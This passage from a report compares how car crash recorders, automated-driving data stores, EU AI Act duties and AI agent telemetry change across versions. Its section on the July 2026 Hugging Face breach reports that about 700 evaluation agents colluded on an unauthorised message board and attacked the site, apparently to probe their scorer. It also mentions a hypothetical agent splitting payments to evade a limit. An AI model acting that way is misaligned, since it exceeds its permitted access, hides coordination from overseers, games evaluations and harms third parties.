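| Time until each front air bag deployed | During the crash | One value each |
| Number of power cycles at the crash and at the download | At each of these times | One value each |
| Number of impacts, time between them, whether the file is complete | During or after the crash | One value each |

The last element helps in checking whether a record is complete. If the power fails while the recorder is saving its data, the file can show that something is missing, whereas a decision log usually gives no sign that an entry was dropped.

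Manufacturers may leave out most elements on a second list, such as steering and engine speed, but if they record one, they must use the prescribed format. The rule also sets a range, accuracy and resolution for each element. This goes further than the Decision Event Schema, which fixes the names of its fields but leaves many of their values open.

### Twenty years of amendments

NHTSA issued the rule in 2006 and amended it in January 2008, before it applied to any car. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders*, the agency revised the ranges and accuracies of some sensors, clarified how recorders should store crashes with several impacts, and gave manufacturers more time. The rule took effect for cars built from September 2012 onward.

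In 2011 NHTSA changed what triggers a crash recording. Until then, an air bag deployment started a recording even if the change in velocity was too small to trigger one. Under the new definition, so does the deployment of any restraint that can't be reset, which would include a single-use seat belt tensioner. A minor crash that tightened the belts without inflating an air bag could therefore leave a record only under the new definition. As a result, the number of recordings might increase across this change without any increase in crashes.

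The largest amendment came in December 2024. For seven elements, including speed and braking, NHTSA increased the recording from 5 seconds at 2 samples per second to 20 seconds at 10 samples per second. NHTSA relied on a Virginia Tech study, which found that the 5-second records missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of road departures. Twenty seconds would cover the driver's actions before the crash in 90% of the cases studied.

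An old record contains 5 × 2 + 1 = 11 samples of each element, and a new one contains 20 × 10 + 1 = 201. An analyst can convert a new record to the old form by keeping the last five seconds and taking every fifth sample, but can't do the reverse because the old recorder never saved the other 190 samples.

The Virginia Tech researchers had to make these conversions themselves. Some of their recorders had stored eight seconds of data, so they cut those records to five seconds to combine them with the rest. Other recorders had taken only one sample per second, so if a record first showed braking four seconds before the crash, the driver might have started braking up to a second earlier. The researchers therefore reported a lower and an upper bound instead of a single corrected time. The shop could also report bounds whenever an old field is coarser than its replacement.

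They couldn't correct every difference. Industry groups pointed out that some recorders from before Part 563 registered steering only when the wheel turned by more than 16 degrees. The current resolution is 5 degrees, so a 10-degree turn would appear as steering in a new record but not in one from those older recorders.

NHTSA originally wanted the longer recordings in all new cars with recorders from September 2027, but in May 2026 it postponed this. Under NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), the requirement applies to 25% of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped cars from September 2028, rising to 50%, then 75%, and reaching 100% from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until September 2032.

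For three years, new cars will produce both kinds of record, and the cars with longer records won't be a random sample. NHTSA chose the schedule to let manufacturers introduce the change when they redesign a model anyway, so the longer records will come mostly from newer designs. If those cars seem to brake earlier, they may have better braking systems. An analyst who wants to compare them with other cars should first convert all the records to five seconds, then compare similar models.

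Manufacturers had argued that some recorders needed more memory and backup power. NHTSA estimated the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per car. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that the change needed little new hardware and that the delay would hold back safety research. NHTSA answered that manufacturers who couldn't meet the earlier date might switch their recorders off, which Part 563 allows. This is a strong point for comparisons over time, because analysts can still compare short records with each other but get no data from a car without a recorder.

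The new rule could also lead manufacturers to record less optional data. General Motors told NHTSA that its latest recorder stored 46 elements from before a crash, far more than the rule requires. NHTSA suggested that manufacturers short of memory could use the space taken up by optional elements. If they do, a researcher may gain 15 seconds of speed data but lose a field that earlier models recorded.

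### Why a physical trigger survives a new car design

A change in velocity of 8 km/h means the same in a petrol car from 2012 as in an electric car from 2026, because it doesn't depend on how the engine works, how many computers the car contains or how its software defines a crash. Investigators can also check it against other evidence, such as damage to the car or video from a nearby shop.

Fields tied to a particular part of the car need more care. Engine speed, for example, is the number of turns the crankshaft makes per minute, but an electric motor has no crankshaft. Part 563 therefore has a second definition for cars with electric motors, based on the shaft that runs from the motor into the gearbox. The accelerator field's name mentions the engine throttle, but the 2011 edition defines it as the acceleration the driver requests, measured at the pedal, so it keeps its meaning when the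 connection between pedal and throttle changes. NHTSA acknowledges that the throttle can lag behind the pedal when that connection is electronic.

Even the physical trigger isn't completely independent of design. Suppose a car runs into a stationary one at 18 km/h and the two stay together after the impact. The stationary car's change in velocity is then

Δv = 18 km/h × m<sub>other</sub> / (m<sub>own</sub> + m<sub>other</sub>)

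where m is the mass of each car. If both weigh 1,500 kg, the stationary car's velocity changes by 9 km/h, which is enough for a recording. If the stationary car weighs 2,500 kg, the change is only 6.75 km/h, so it makes no recording unless a restraint deploys. As cars get heavier, the same collisions could leave fewer records. The trigger still means the same thing in both cars, but the number of recordings isn't a measure of the number of collisions.

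The clock can also start at different points. In some cars it starts when the velocity has changed by more than 0.8 km/h within 20 milliseconds, and in others when the air bag software wakes up, which depends on how the manufacturer designed it. These differences are usually small beside a 20-second record, though they might matter for air bag timing.

Physical data also leave out intentions. A record of "brake on" may mean that the driver wanted to stop, was switching off the cruise control or was resting a foot on the pedal. Once software can drive the car, the data can't show whether a person or the software applied the brake.

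### Recording the choices of an automated car

UN Regulation 157 deals with this problem. It comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) and covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads while the driver remains available to take over. UNECE requires every car with such a system to have a data storage system for automated driving, usually shortened to DSSAD. It doesn't measure speed many times a second. Instead, it makes an entry whenever one of a fixed list of events occurs:

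| Subject | Events the car must record |
|---|---|
| Control | Activation, and deactivation by the off switch, steering, accelerator or brake |
| Takeover request | A demand that the driver take over, with one of eight reasons |
| Driver input | The system reduces or ignores what the driver does |
| Danger | Start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision, the EDR's trigger, a minimum risk manoeuvre |
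| Faults | A severe failure of the system or the car |
| Lane changes | Start, end and abortion of a lane change, and deliberate crossing of a lane marking |

The reasons for a takeover request include a planned event, an unplanned event, a system failure and an unavailable driver. Each entry needs the event, the reason where there is one, the date and the time to the nearest second. A short trip might leave this log, with an invented software number:

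```
2026-06-12 14:02:10 UTC  activation                          software A4
2026-06-12 14:20:45 UTC  takeover request: planned event     software A4
2026-06-12 14:20:51 UTC  deactivation: steering              software A4
```

The log shows that the software drove for 18 minutes and 41 seconds and that the driver took control six seconds after the takeover request. An analyst can also add up the time between each activation and the next deactivation to calculate takeover requests per hour of automated driving, a rate that stays comparable even if one driver uses the system far more than another.

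To prevent gaps in the record, the regulation doesn't let the driver activate the system unless the recorder is working. If the recorder fails during a trip, the system has to ask the driver to take over. This is similar to a permission check that blocks a refund when its log is unavailable.

The car can overwrite entries, starting with the oldest. A note in the regulation equates 2,500 timestamps with about six months of use. If a software update doubled the rate of events, the same memory would cover only about three months but still hold 2,500 timestamps. The analyst therefore has to divide the count by the time the entries cover.

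Some entries are also conditional. The car must keep the start of a lane change only if another event soon follows, such as a collision within 30 seconds. Investigators can see what led up to an accident, but no one can calculate from these records what share of all lane changes the system aborts, because most of the successful ones may be missing.

### The software version and the limits of fixed events

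An update can change a car's automated driving software, so it must be possible to identify which software was installed at the time of each event. For this, UNECE uses an identification number called R157SWIN, which links the software to the vehicle's official approval. If the car doesn't hold the number, the manufacturer has to tell the approval authority which software versions belong to which approval.

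This is better than most of the agent formats, which make the exact model version optional. But two versions of the software can share the same number, because a companion rule, UN Regulation 156, requires a manufacturer to change it only when an update leads to a new or extended approval. An analyst looking for the effect of a small update would also need the individual software versions.

Manufacturers also have some freedom in deciding when an event has occurred. A car can record a takeover request due to an unavailable driver only after it detects that the driver is unavailable. It checks for signs of availability using criteria that the manufacturer chooses and justifies. Each criterion may have a time limit of up to 30 seconds. After that, the car warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must request a takeover.

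Suppose one manufacturer's car warns the driver after 10 seconds without a sign of availability, another's warns after 30, and both wait the full 15 seconds after the warning before requesting a takeover. If a driver gives no sign of availability for 40 seconds, the first car requests a takeover after 25 seconds. The second would do so only after 45, so it logs no request. Both logs are correct as records of how often each car requests a takeover. If someone uses them to compare how attentive drivers are, measurement invariance fails because the same behaviour produces different records.

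The definition of an event can also change. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, experts proposed in 2022 that the entry for an aborted lane change refer to the lane change "manoeuvre" instead of the "procedure". The procedure begins when the car starts to indicate, while the manoeuvre is the movement across the marking. A car that indicates and then stays in its lane has aborted the procedure without starting the manoeuvre. The event keeps the same letter in the regulation's list, so someone who combines old and new logs could mistake a drop caused by the narrower definition for an improvement in driving.

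The same experts said the DSSAD was meant to monitor overall safety and show when the automated system was in control. They accepted that courts might use the data to decide who was liable, but did not design the requirements for this. After a crash, investigators can read the DSSAD's entries from the preceding 30 seconds, which show who was driving, together with the EDR's measurements of what the car did. If there were no entries in those 30 seconds, the car must supply the last activation or deactivation since it was switched on.

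On 24 June 2026, UNECE adopted rules for cars that need no driver, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). These cars must store safety-relevant data for oversight, according to UN News (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the final amendments to the new regulation, No. 185, included last-minute changes to its data recording specifications.

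In April 2026 the working group agreed to require visual images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it in a related draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Images take up more space and raise more privacy problems than a list of events, but, like the shop's stored messages, they let an analyst recode old cases, for example to count near misses with cyclists separately.

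It isn't clear whether the two generations of records will match. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Sweden's representative asked whether UNECE planned to align the older provisions in Regulation 157 with the newer ones. In the United States, NHTSA still treats crash recorders and DSSADs as separate systems. In May 2026, it declined to add a DSSAD technical standard to Part 563 because Congress had asked only about the length of crash recordings. If the United States votes for a global rule on these systems, NHTSA will have to start a separate procedure to consider it.

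### Counting disengagements and crashes

Regulators also collect reports about automated cars, and two American series show how such reports can become hard to compare. California requires companies that test automated cars on public roads to report disengagements every year. A disengagement occurs when the automated mode ends because the technology has failed or because safe operation requires the test driver to take over. Whether safety required a takeover is a matter of judgement. A cautious driver may take over long before a confident one would, and a company may decide afterwards that a takeover was unnecessary.

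Apple's report for 2018 is an extreme case because the company changed its counting rule partway through the year. It reported about 69,500 disengagements over some 79,700 miles, or one every 1.1 miles. From July, it counted only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a breach of traffic rules, and reported 28 over 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. Nearly all the others came from the roughly 23,600 miles before July, at about three per mile. The cars may have improved during the year, but a fall this steep mostly reflects the new way of counting. Ranking Apple's figure against another company's would therefore have compared counts based on different definitions.

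The state had not changed its definition, so a reader who checked only the regulation would have found no reason for a break in the series. In 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of system failures that affect the driving task. This should leave less to the test driver's judgement, although companies will still have to decide which failures qualify.

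NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021, instead requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system or an advanced driver assistance system was active within the 30 seconds before impact. A crash is easier to define than a necessary takeover, but the reporting thresholds are harder to set, and NHTSA has amended them. Since June 2025, companies have had to report minor crashes of automated cars only if they expect the property damage to exceed $1,000, where previously any damage was enough. For driver assistance systems, they no longer have to report a crash just because the car was towed away.

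Suppose a company's automated cars have 100 reportable crashes a month before the amendment, and 30 of them cause nothing worse than damage under $1,000. The month after the amendment, the cars have the same number of crashes of each kind, but the company reports only 70. The apparent 30% fall comes entirely from the new threshold. An analyst can correct for this by removing the minor crashes from the earlier months, if the old reports describe the damage well enough to estimate its cost. The analyst can't add the minor crashes back to the later months, because the company never reported them.

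The amendment is dated and its text is public, so readers at least know where to look for the break. This makes the crash reports easier to use over time than the disengagement reports, in which a company can change its practice at any moment. Neither the old nor the new crash reports include miles driven, so an analyst who wants a crash rate has to find the mileage elsewhere.

### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

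The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess whether a person can repay a loan. The shop's refund agent probably isn't covered, but a similar agent that sorted applications for a job in the shop's warehouse normally would be.

Article 12 requires such a system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. Its logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

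- identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification
- helping the provider, the company that develops the system, to monitor it after the sale
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to monitor its operation

The article prescribes no format and no general list of events or fields. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. These must log at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

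Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. Data protection law may require a shorter period for personal data. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

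A deployer who deletes every log after six months can compare June with August, but not with the following June, so seasonal patterns will be hard to separate from changes in the system. The deployer could at least keep monthly totals for longer.

The duties don't apply yet. They were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

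### The standards that may fill in the details

Technical standards could make the Act's general duties more specific. The closest international project is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. According to its public abstract, the standard provides common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use with a risk management system. An information model describes the kinds of data in a log and how they relate, which is at least a step towards a schema. The abstract doesn't name any fields, so readers can't tell from it whether two logs that follow the standard would be comparable. The text became a draft international standard in 2025, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment.

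The European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It comes from the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. Companies don't have to follow such standards. But if the European Commission publishes the reference of a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Many companies would probably then adopt it, because otherwise they would have to show in some other way that their logs are adequate.

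### Fixed fields or fixed purposes?

Fixed fields are clearly better for comparison. A crash investigator can compare records from ten manufacturers because speed, braking and seat belt status are defined the same way in all of them. Two companies with AI hiring systems could both argue that they meet the purposes of Article 12 even if one logs a score for every applicant and the other logs only errors and unusual cases. Nobody could then use the logs to compare the two systems' rejection rates. The first company could also switch to the second method after an update, which would end its own series of applicant scores.

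The argument for fixed purposes is that the AI Act covers very different systems. A list of fields that suited a hiring tool, a medical device and a power-grid controller would be either very short or full of entries that didn't apply. Cars are much more alike, yet NHTSA took 18 years to extend the recording from 5 to 20 seconds, and the last large manufacturers are due to comply 25 years after the original rule. AI agents change faster than cars, and a detailed list written when the EU first drafted the Act in 2021 would probably not have included tool calls or sub-agents.

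Fixing the purposes of a log, as Article 12 does, also gives companies a reason to record something new when a new risk appears. Part 563 instead fixes a list of data, and a carmaker can comply without recording whether software or a person was driving, because that item wasn't on the list in 2006. Under Article 12, a provider who discovers that its agent splits payments to avoid a limit would have a hard time defending a log in which the splitting can't be seen.

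But the variety of AI systems doesn't explain why the Act fixes so little. Any system can record the time, its software version and its schema version, and comparisons over time depend on these fields. The rule for biometric systems shows that the EU was willing to list fields where the use is narrow enough. Regulation 157 requires a short list of events, each recorded with a software version, and leaves the design of the driving system to the manufacturer. The European standards for AI could similarly require a small common core of fields and let each industry define its own decision types. Until they do, a company that wants to compare its logs across updates has to set stricter rules for itself than the Act does.

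## What do AI developers log about their agents, and what have investigators found missing?

A company that sets its own logging rules usually has to start with whatever its agent's developer lets it export. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have detailed public documentation on their exports. Both can send records in OpenTelemetry's format to a monitoring system the customer chooses, but only after the customer turns on the export.

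### What Claude Code and Codex can export

Claude Code exports metrics, such as session and token counts, and records of individual events. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists more than 20 types of event, including prompts, requests to the model, decisions on whether a tool may run, and tool results. Other types cover sub-agents, refusals by the model, and changes to the rules on which actions need approval. Tracing, still in beta, links the steps of a run and measures how long each tool call waited for permission.

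OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives a similar list of events for Codex, including conversation starts, model requests, prompts, tool approval decisions and tool results.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Export to the customer's system | Off by default | Off by default |
| Permission decision | Accept or reject, with six possible sources | Approved or denied, with the source |
| Text of prompts | Off by default | Off by default |
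| Tool results | Duration, success and size; content is optional | Duration, success and a snippet of the output |
| Reasoning effort | With each model request | At the start of a conversation |
| Software version | In a block about the sender; as a label on each metric only if turned on | With each event |
| Schema version | None listed | None listed |

Neither list of fields includes a schema version, so an analyst has to use the software's release number to work out which rules a record follows.

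Both agents record permission decisions well. These records show whether a tool call was allowed to run, and by whom, but not the set of options the agent had. To recover those options from Claude Code, the customer has to turn on logging of the full requests to the model, which include the list of tools.

With the default settings, the refund log would be almost useless to the manager. Suppose the shop builds its agent with Anthropic's Agent SDK, which runs Claude Code in the background and relies on it for logging. The shop connects its own payment and escalation tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents tools. By default, Claude Code replaces the names of such tools with "mcp_tool", so a payment and an escalation look the same in the log. If the agent refuses a refund in a text reply, the log records the reply's length but not its wording. The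 shop can turn on tool names and reply text through separate settings, but it can't add them to old records.

In an account of how it runs Codex internally, OpenAI (2026) shows a configuration with prompt logging turned on, which is not the default. When its security software flags something unusual on an employee's computer, an AI system reads the original request, the approvals and the tool results, and reports to the security team. OpenAI explains that ordinary security logs show that a file changed or a process started, but not why.

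Customers may also lose records without noticing. If someone runs Codex's command-line version with network access turned off, the export can't reach the monitoring system. The log then covers only runs with network access, which may involve different tasks from the missing runs. By default, Codex also sends OpenAI anonymous usage data labelled with the model and the Codex version, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. OpenAI may therefore have a continuous series of figures when the customer does not.

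Claude Code also saves a transcript of each session on the user's computer. These transcripts could be used for recoding, but Claude Code deletes them after 30 days by default, and their format can change with any release. Since version 2.1.227, an exported event records how many transcripts each cleanup deleted, so a customer can at least distinguish deleted transcripts from ones that never existed.

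### Fields that changed meaning between releases

Claude Code's documentation lists several changes that would distort a comparison over time. Before version 2.1.216, if a permission request failed for technical reasons, the log recorded the source of the decision as "user_reject", as though a person had refused. Later versions record it as "config", which also covers decisions that the settings made automatically. Suppose a log contains 30 user rejections in June, 10 of which were technical failures. If the same events occur in July after an upgrade, the log will contain 20, and users will appear more willing to approve the agent's actions.

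Another change, in Claude Code 2.1.214, corrected inflated cost metrics. When the software between Claude Code and the model reported token use in several parts, earlier versions counted roughly one extra request for each part after the first. A reply reported in three parts therefore appeared to cost about three times as much as it did. An operator could mistake the drop after the fix for a more efficient model.

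Anthropic gives the version number for each of these changes, so an analyst who knows which release wrote a record can often correct for them or mark a break. But the label that would let an analyst split metrics by release is off by default. Anthropic presents this setting as a way to limit the number of separate series, which affects storage costs and speed. The block about the sender still includes a version number, but for sessions in the desktop app's Code tab it is the app's version, not Claude Code's.

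Even within one release, the same behaviour can produce different records. Suppose a user approves a tool call and chooses "don't ask again", and the agent then makes nine more calls that match the saved rule. In an interactive session, one decision is logged as the user's and nine as coming from the settings, but in a session run through the Agent SDK, all ten are logged as the user's. In this example, a company that moved its agent from interactive sessions to the SDK would see the share of calls that a person appears to have approved rise from 10% to 100%, even if its staff did nothing differently.

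A count of logged refusals can overstate how many refusals users saw. When one model refuses a request, Anthropic's servers can pass the request to another model. If the second model refuses too, Claude Code may log both refusals. Suppose the first model refuses 100 requests, and the second answers 80 of them and refuses 20. The log would then contain 120 refusals, six times the 20 that users saw. An analyst can count only those 20 by using a field in each event that shows whether the servers had already retried the request.

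Codex has changed the same kind of field. It can send approval requests to a reviewer agent instead of a person. In March 2026 a code change, *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026), gave the reviewer agent's approvals their own source value, "automated_reviewer". Earlier records lack this value, so their source field alone can't separate a person's approvals from the reviewer agent's. OpenAI's documentation describes only two sources, the configuration and the user, so someone who wrote a query from it could miss the third.

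### Logs from evaluations

In an evaluation, the tester controls the tasks and usually the harness. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework that logs every task by default. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, each log has a "version" field with a whole number, currently 2, that identifies the file format. The log also holds the task, model, settings, overall results and each sample (a test case with its input, output and score). Users can print the full schema with a single command.

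The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF), from the evaluation framework Harbor, describes a run as a numbered list of steps by the user, the agent or the system. It marks its schema version with a text label such as "ATIF-v1.4". Unlike Inspect's single number, this label can distinguish small additions from changes that older programs can't read.

The logging software can also have faults that neither label reveals. UK AISI's release notes for Inspect list fixes to how it reads and writes logs. Inspect used to read truncated logs as if they were empty, but now it reports an error. An analyst using the older version could have concluded that a test had produced no results when the log file was damaged. To know which faults might affect a log, an analyst needs the version of the software that wrote it and the version that read it.

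Inspect handles corrections better than most agent logs do. If a tester changes a score, for example because the grading program had a bug, the log keeps the original score and adds the new one, along with who changed it and why. Similarly, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes a record of each change to the settings during a run, with the old and new values, the time and the person responsible.

Analysts still have to use this history carefully. Suppose a tester removes the time limit after 60 of 100 samples have finished. Inspect can calculate the settings at the end of the run, but these include no time limit, even though 60 samples had one. The analyst can separate the two groups by the time of the change.

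Restarting a test can also inflate the sample count. If a test stops after 80 of 100 samples, Inspect can reuse those 80 when the tester restarts the test, and writes the result to a new file. An analyst who adds up the samples in both files would get 180 instead of 100. The two files share a task identifier, so they can find the duplicates.

By default, Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. These records are enough to check that the connection works, but they aren't a random sample. A tester who wants to study the exact requests throughout a run has to turn on full logging beforehand.

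Inspect's log format is public, so other organisations can build on it. Transluce's *Inspect*, for example, documents a tool that converts Inspect logs into the format used by Docent, Transluce's software.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Developers also turn records of work into statistics. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure covers work rated AL4, the level at which Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

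Both figures refer to the same company and level, but they are comparable only if Anthropic also used the same rater and definitions in both months and divided the work into pieces in the same way. The two percentages can't show whether it did.

An error by the rater could account for some of the rise. Suppose the rater recognises all the work that Claude leads but also wrongly assigns a share *f* of the remaining work to that level. If the true share is *p*, the reported share is

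p + f × (1 − p)

If the reported share is 26% and *f* is 5%, the true share is about 22%. The true share could have stayed at 1% only if the rater misjudged about a quarter of the other work. Rating errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but they could easily shift the reported share by several percentage points.

How the records divide work into tasks could matter more. Suppose an index counts tasks, and in February people lead 99 tasks and Claude leads one. In August the work is the same, but the records split Claude's one task into 35 smaller ones. Claude now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%. The split would not raise Claude's share if the index weighted each task by the time a person would need for it.

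Anthropic could test for both problems by having the August rater relabel the February records and asking staff to check a random sample from each month. Outsiders can't run these tests without the underlying records, which describe research that Anthropic has commercial reasons to keep private.

### The records of the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows what logs can contribute to a real investigation. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents, which were taking part in an evaluation, had probably carried it out.

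The published figures come from different organisations and count different things. The often-cited 17,600 actions come from Hugging Face's own account. METR investigated the agents' behaviour independently and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The two figures can't reliably be combined, for example to calculate how many messages the agents needed for each action, because actions and messages are different units and some of the messages may have had nothing to do with the attack.

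METR found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents, or 58%, had joined the attack. An agent might act against the target, pass a useful file to another agent or only discuss the plan, so an investigator who defined joining differently would get a different total from the same records.

METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The same action could serve either purpose, so it would be hard to tell which one an agent had without a record of its messages or stated reasoning.

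Investigators could recover only some of the logs, so a range would reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure. Suppose the records were incomplete for 100 of the 500 agents that METR didn't count as attackers. If none of those 100 had joined the attack, the share of attackers would stay at 58%, and if all of them had, it would be 67%. The range would show how much the missing records could change the share, though it would be wrong if some of the 700 agents counted as attackers had been misclassified.

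The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, so a fixed list of decision points would probably have missed the message board, just as it would probably have missed the forged invoices in the refund example. Investigators could learn about the board only from records that covered more than the expected decisions, such as full transcripts, network traffic or the board's contents.

### Can outsiders compare developers?

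Outsiders can only roughly compare Claude Code and Codex using the records they export. Both record whether a tool call got permission, so an analyst could translate "accept" and "approved" into a single value. But the rates would still reflect the products' rules as well as the agents' behaviour. By default, Codex runs commands inside the project folder without asking, and asks when a command needs the network. If it asks for approval less often than Claude Code on the same tasks, its rules may allow more, even if both agents attempt the same actions.

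An evaluation in Inspect allows a fairer comparison, because one tester can give models from several developers the same tasks and tools and record them all the same way. But this tests the models in the tester's harness, and customers use them in other products. A company choosing between Claude Code and Codex would learn more from running both on a fixed set of its own tasks and comparing the files they produce and the test results.

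Privacy is the clearest reason developers and their customers share so few records. Prompts can contain source code and personal data. Claude Code can log full requests, which include the entire conversation, and its events can also contain the user's email address. OpenAI advises customers to keep prompt logging off unless their policy explicitly permits it, and to treat tool inputs and outputs as sensitive.

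Storage costs matter more for long runs because each request to a model usually repeats the conversation so far. If every request adds one message, a log of 100 full requests contains 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages, and a log of 1,000 contains 500,500. UK AISI made logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller by storing repeated messages only once and compressing the files more efficiently. Claude Code instead cuts off long content at 60 kilobytes by default, although customers can save the full requests as separate files. Storage costs are therefore a weak excuse for a company that keeps only the most important runs in full.

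Trade secrets are harder to work around. Claude Code removes the model's extended thinking from logged requests and responses, and no setting restores it. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, but one of its categories for refused requests is "reasoning_extraction", which suggests that it wants to stop people from copying the model's reasoning. An outside investigator would need the developer's cooperation to get this text.

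Access to records can also depend on the customer's plan. OpenAI provides Codex activity logs to Enterprise and Edu customers through its compliance platform. Anthropic limits the export of events from Cowork, another of its agents, to Team and Enterprise plans, according to the Cowork edition of *Monitoring*.

Developers could still publish simple counts despite these limits. For each release, Anthropic and OpenAI could report how many tool calls their agents proposed on a common set of tasks, how many needed approval and how many a person rejected. These figures would contain no prompts or reasoning and take up almost no space, but the companies would first have to agree on what counts as one tool call and one human decision.
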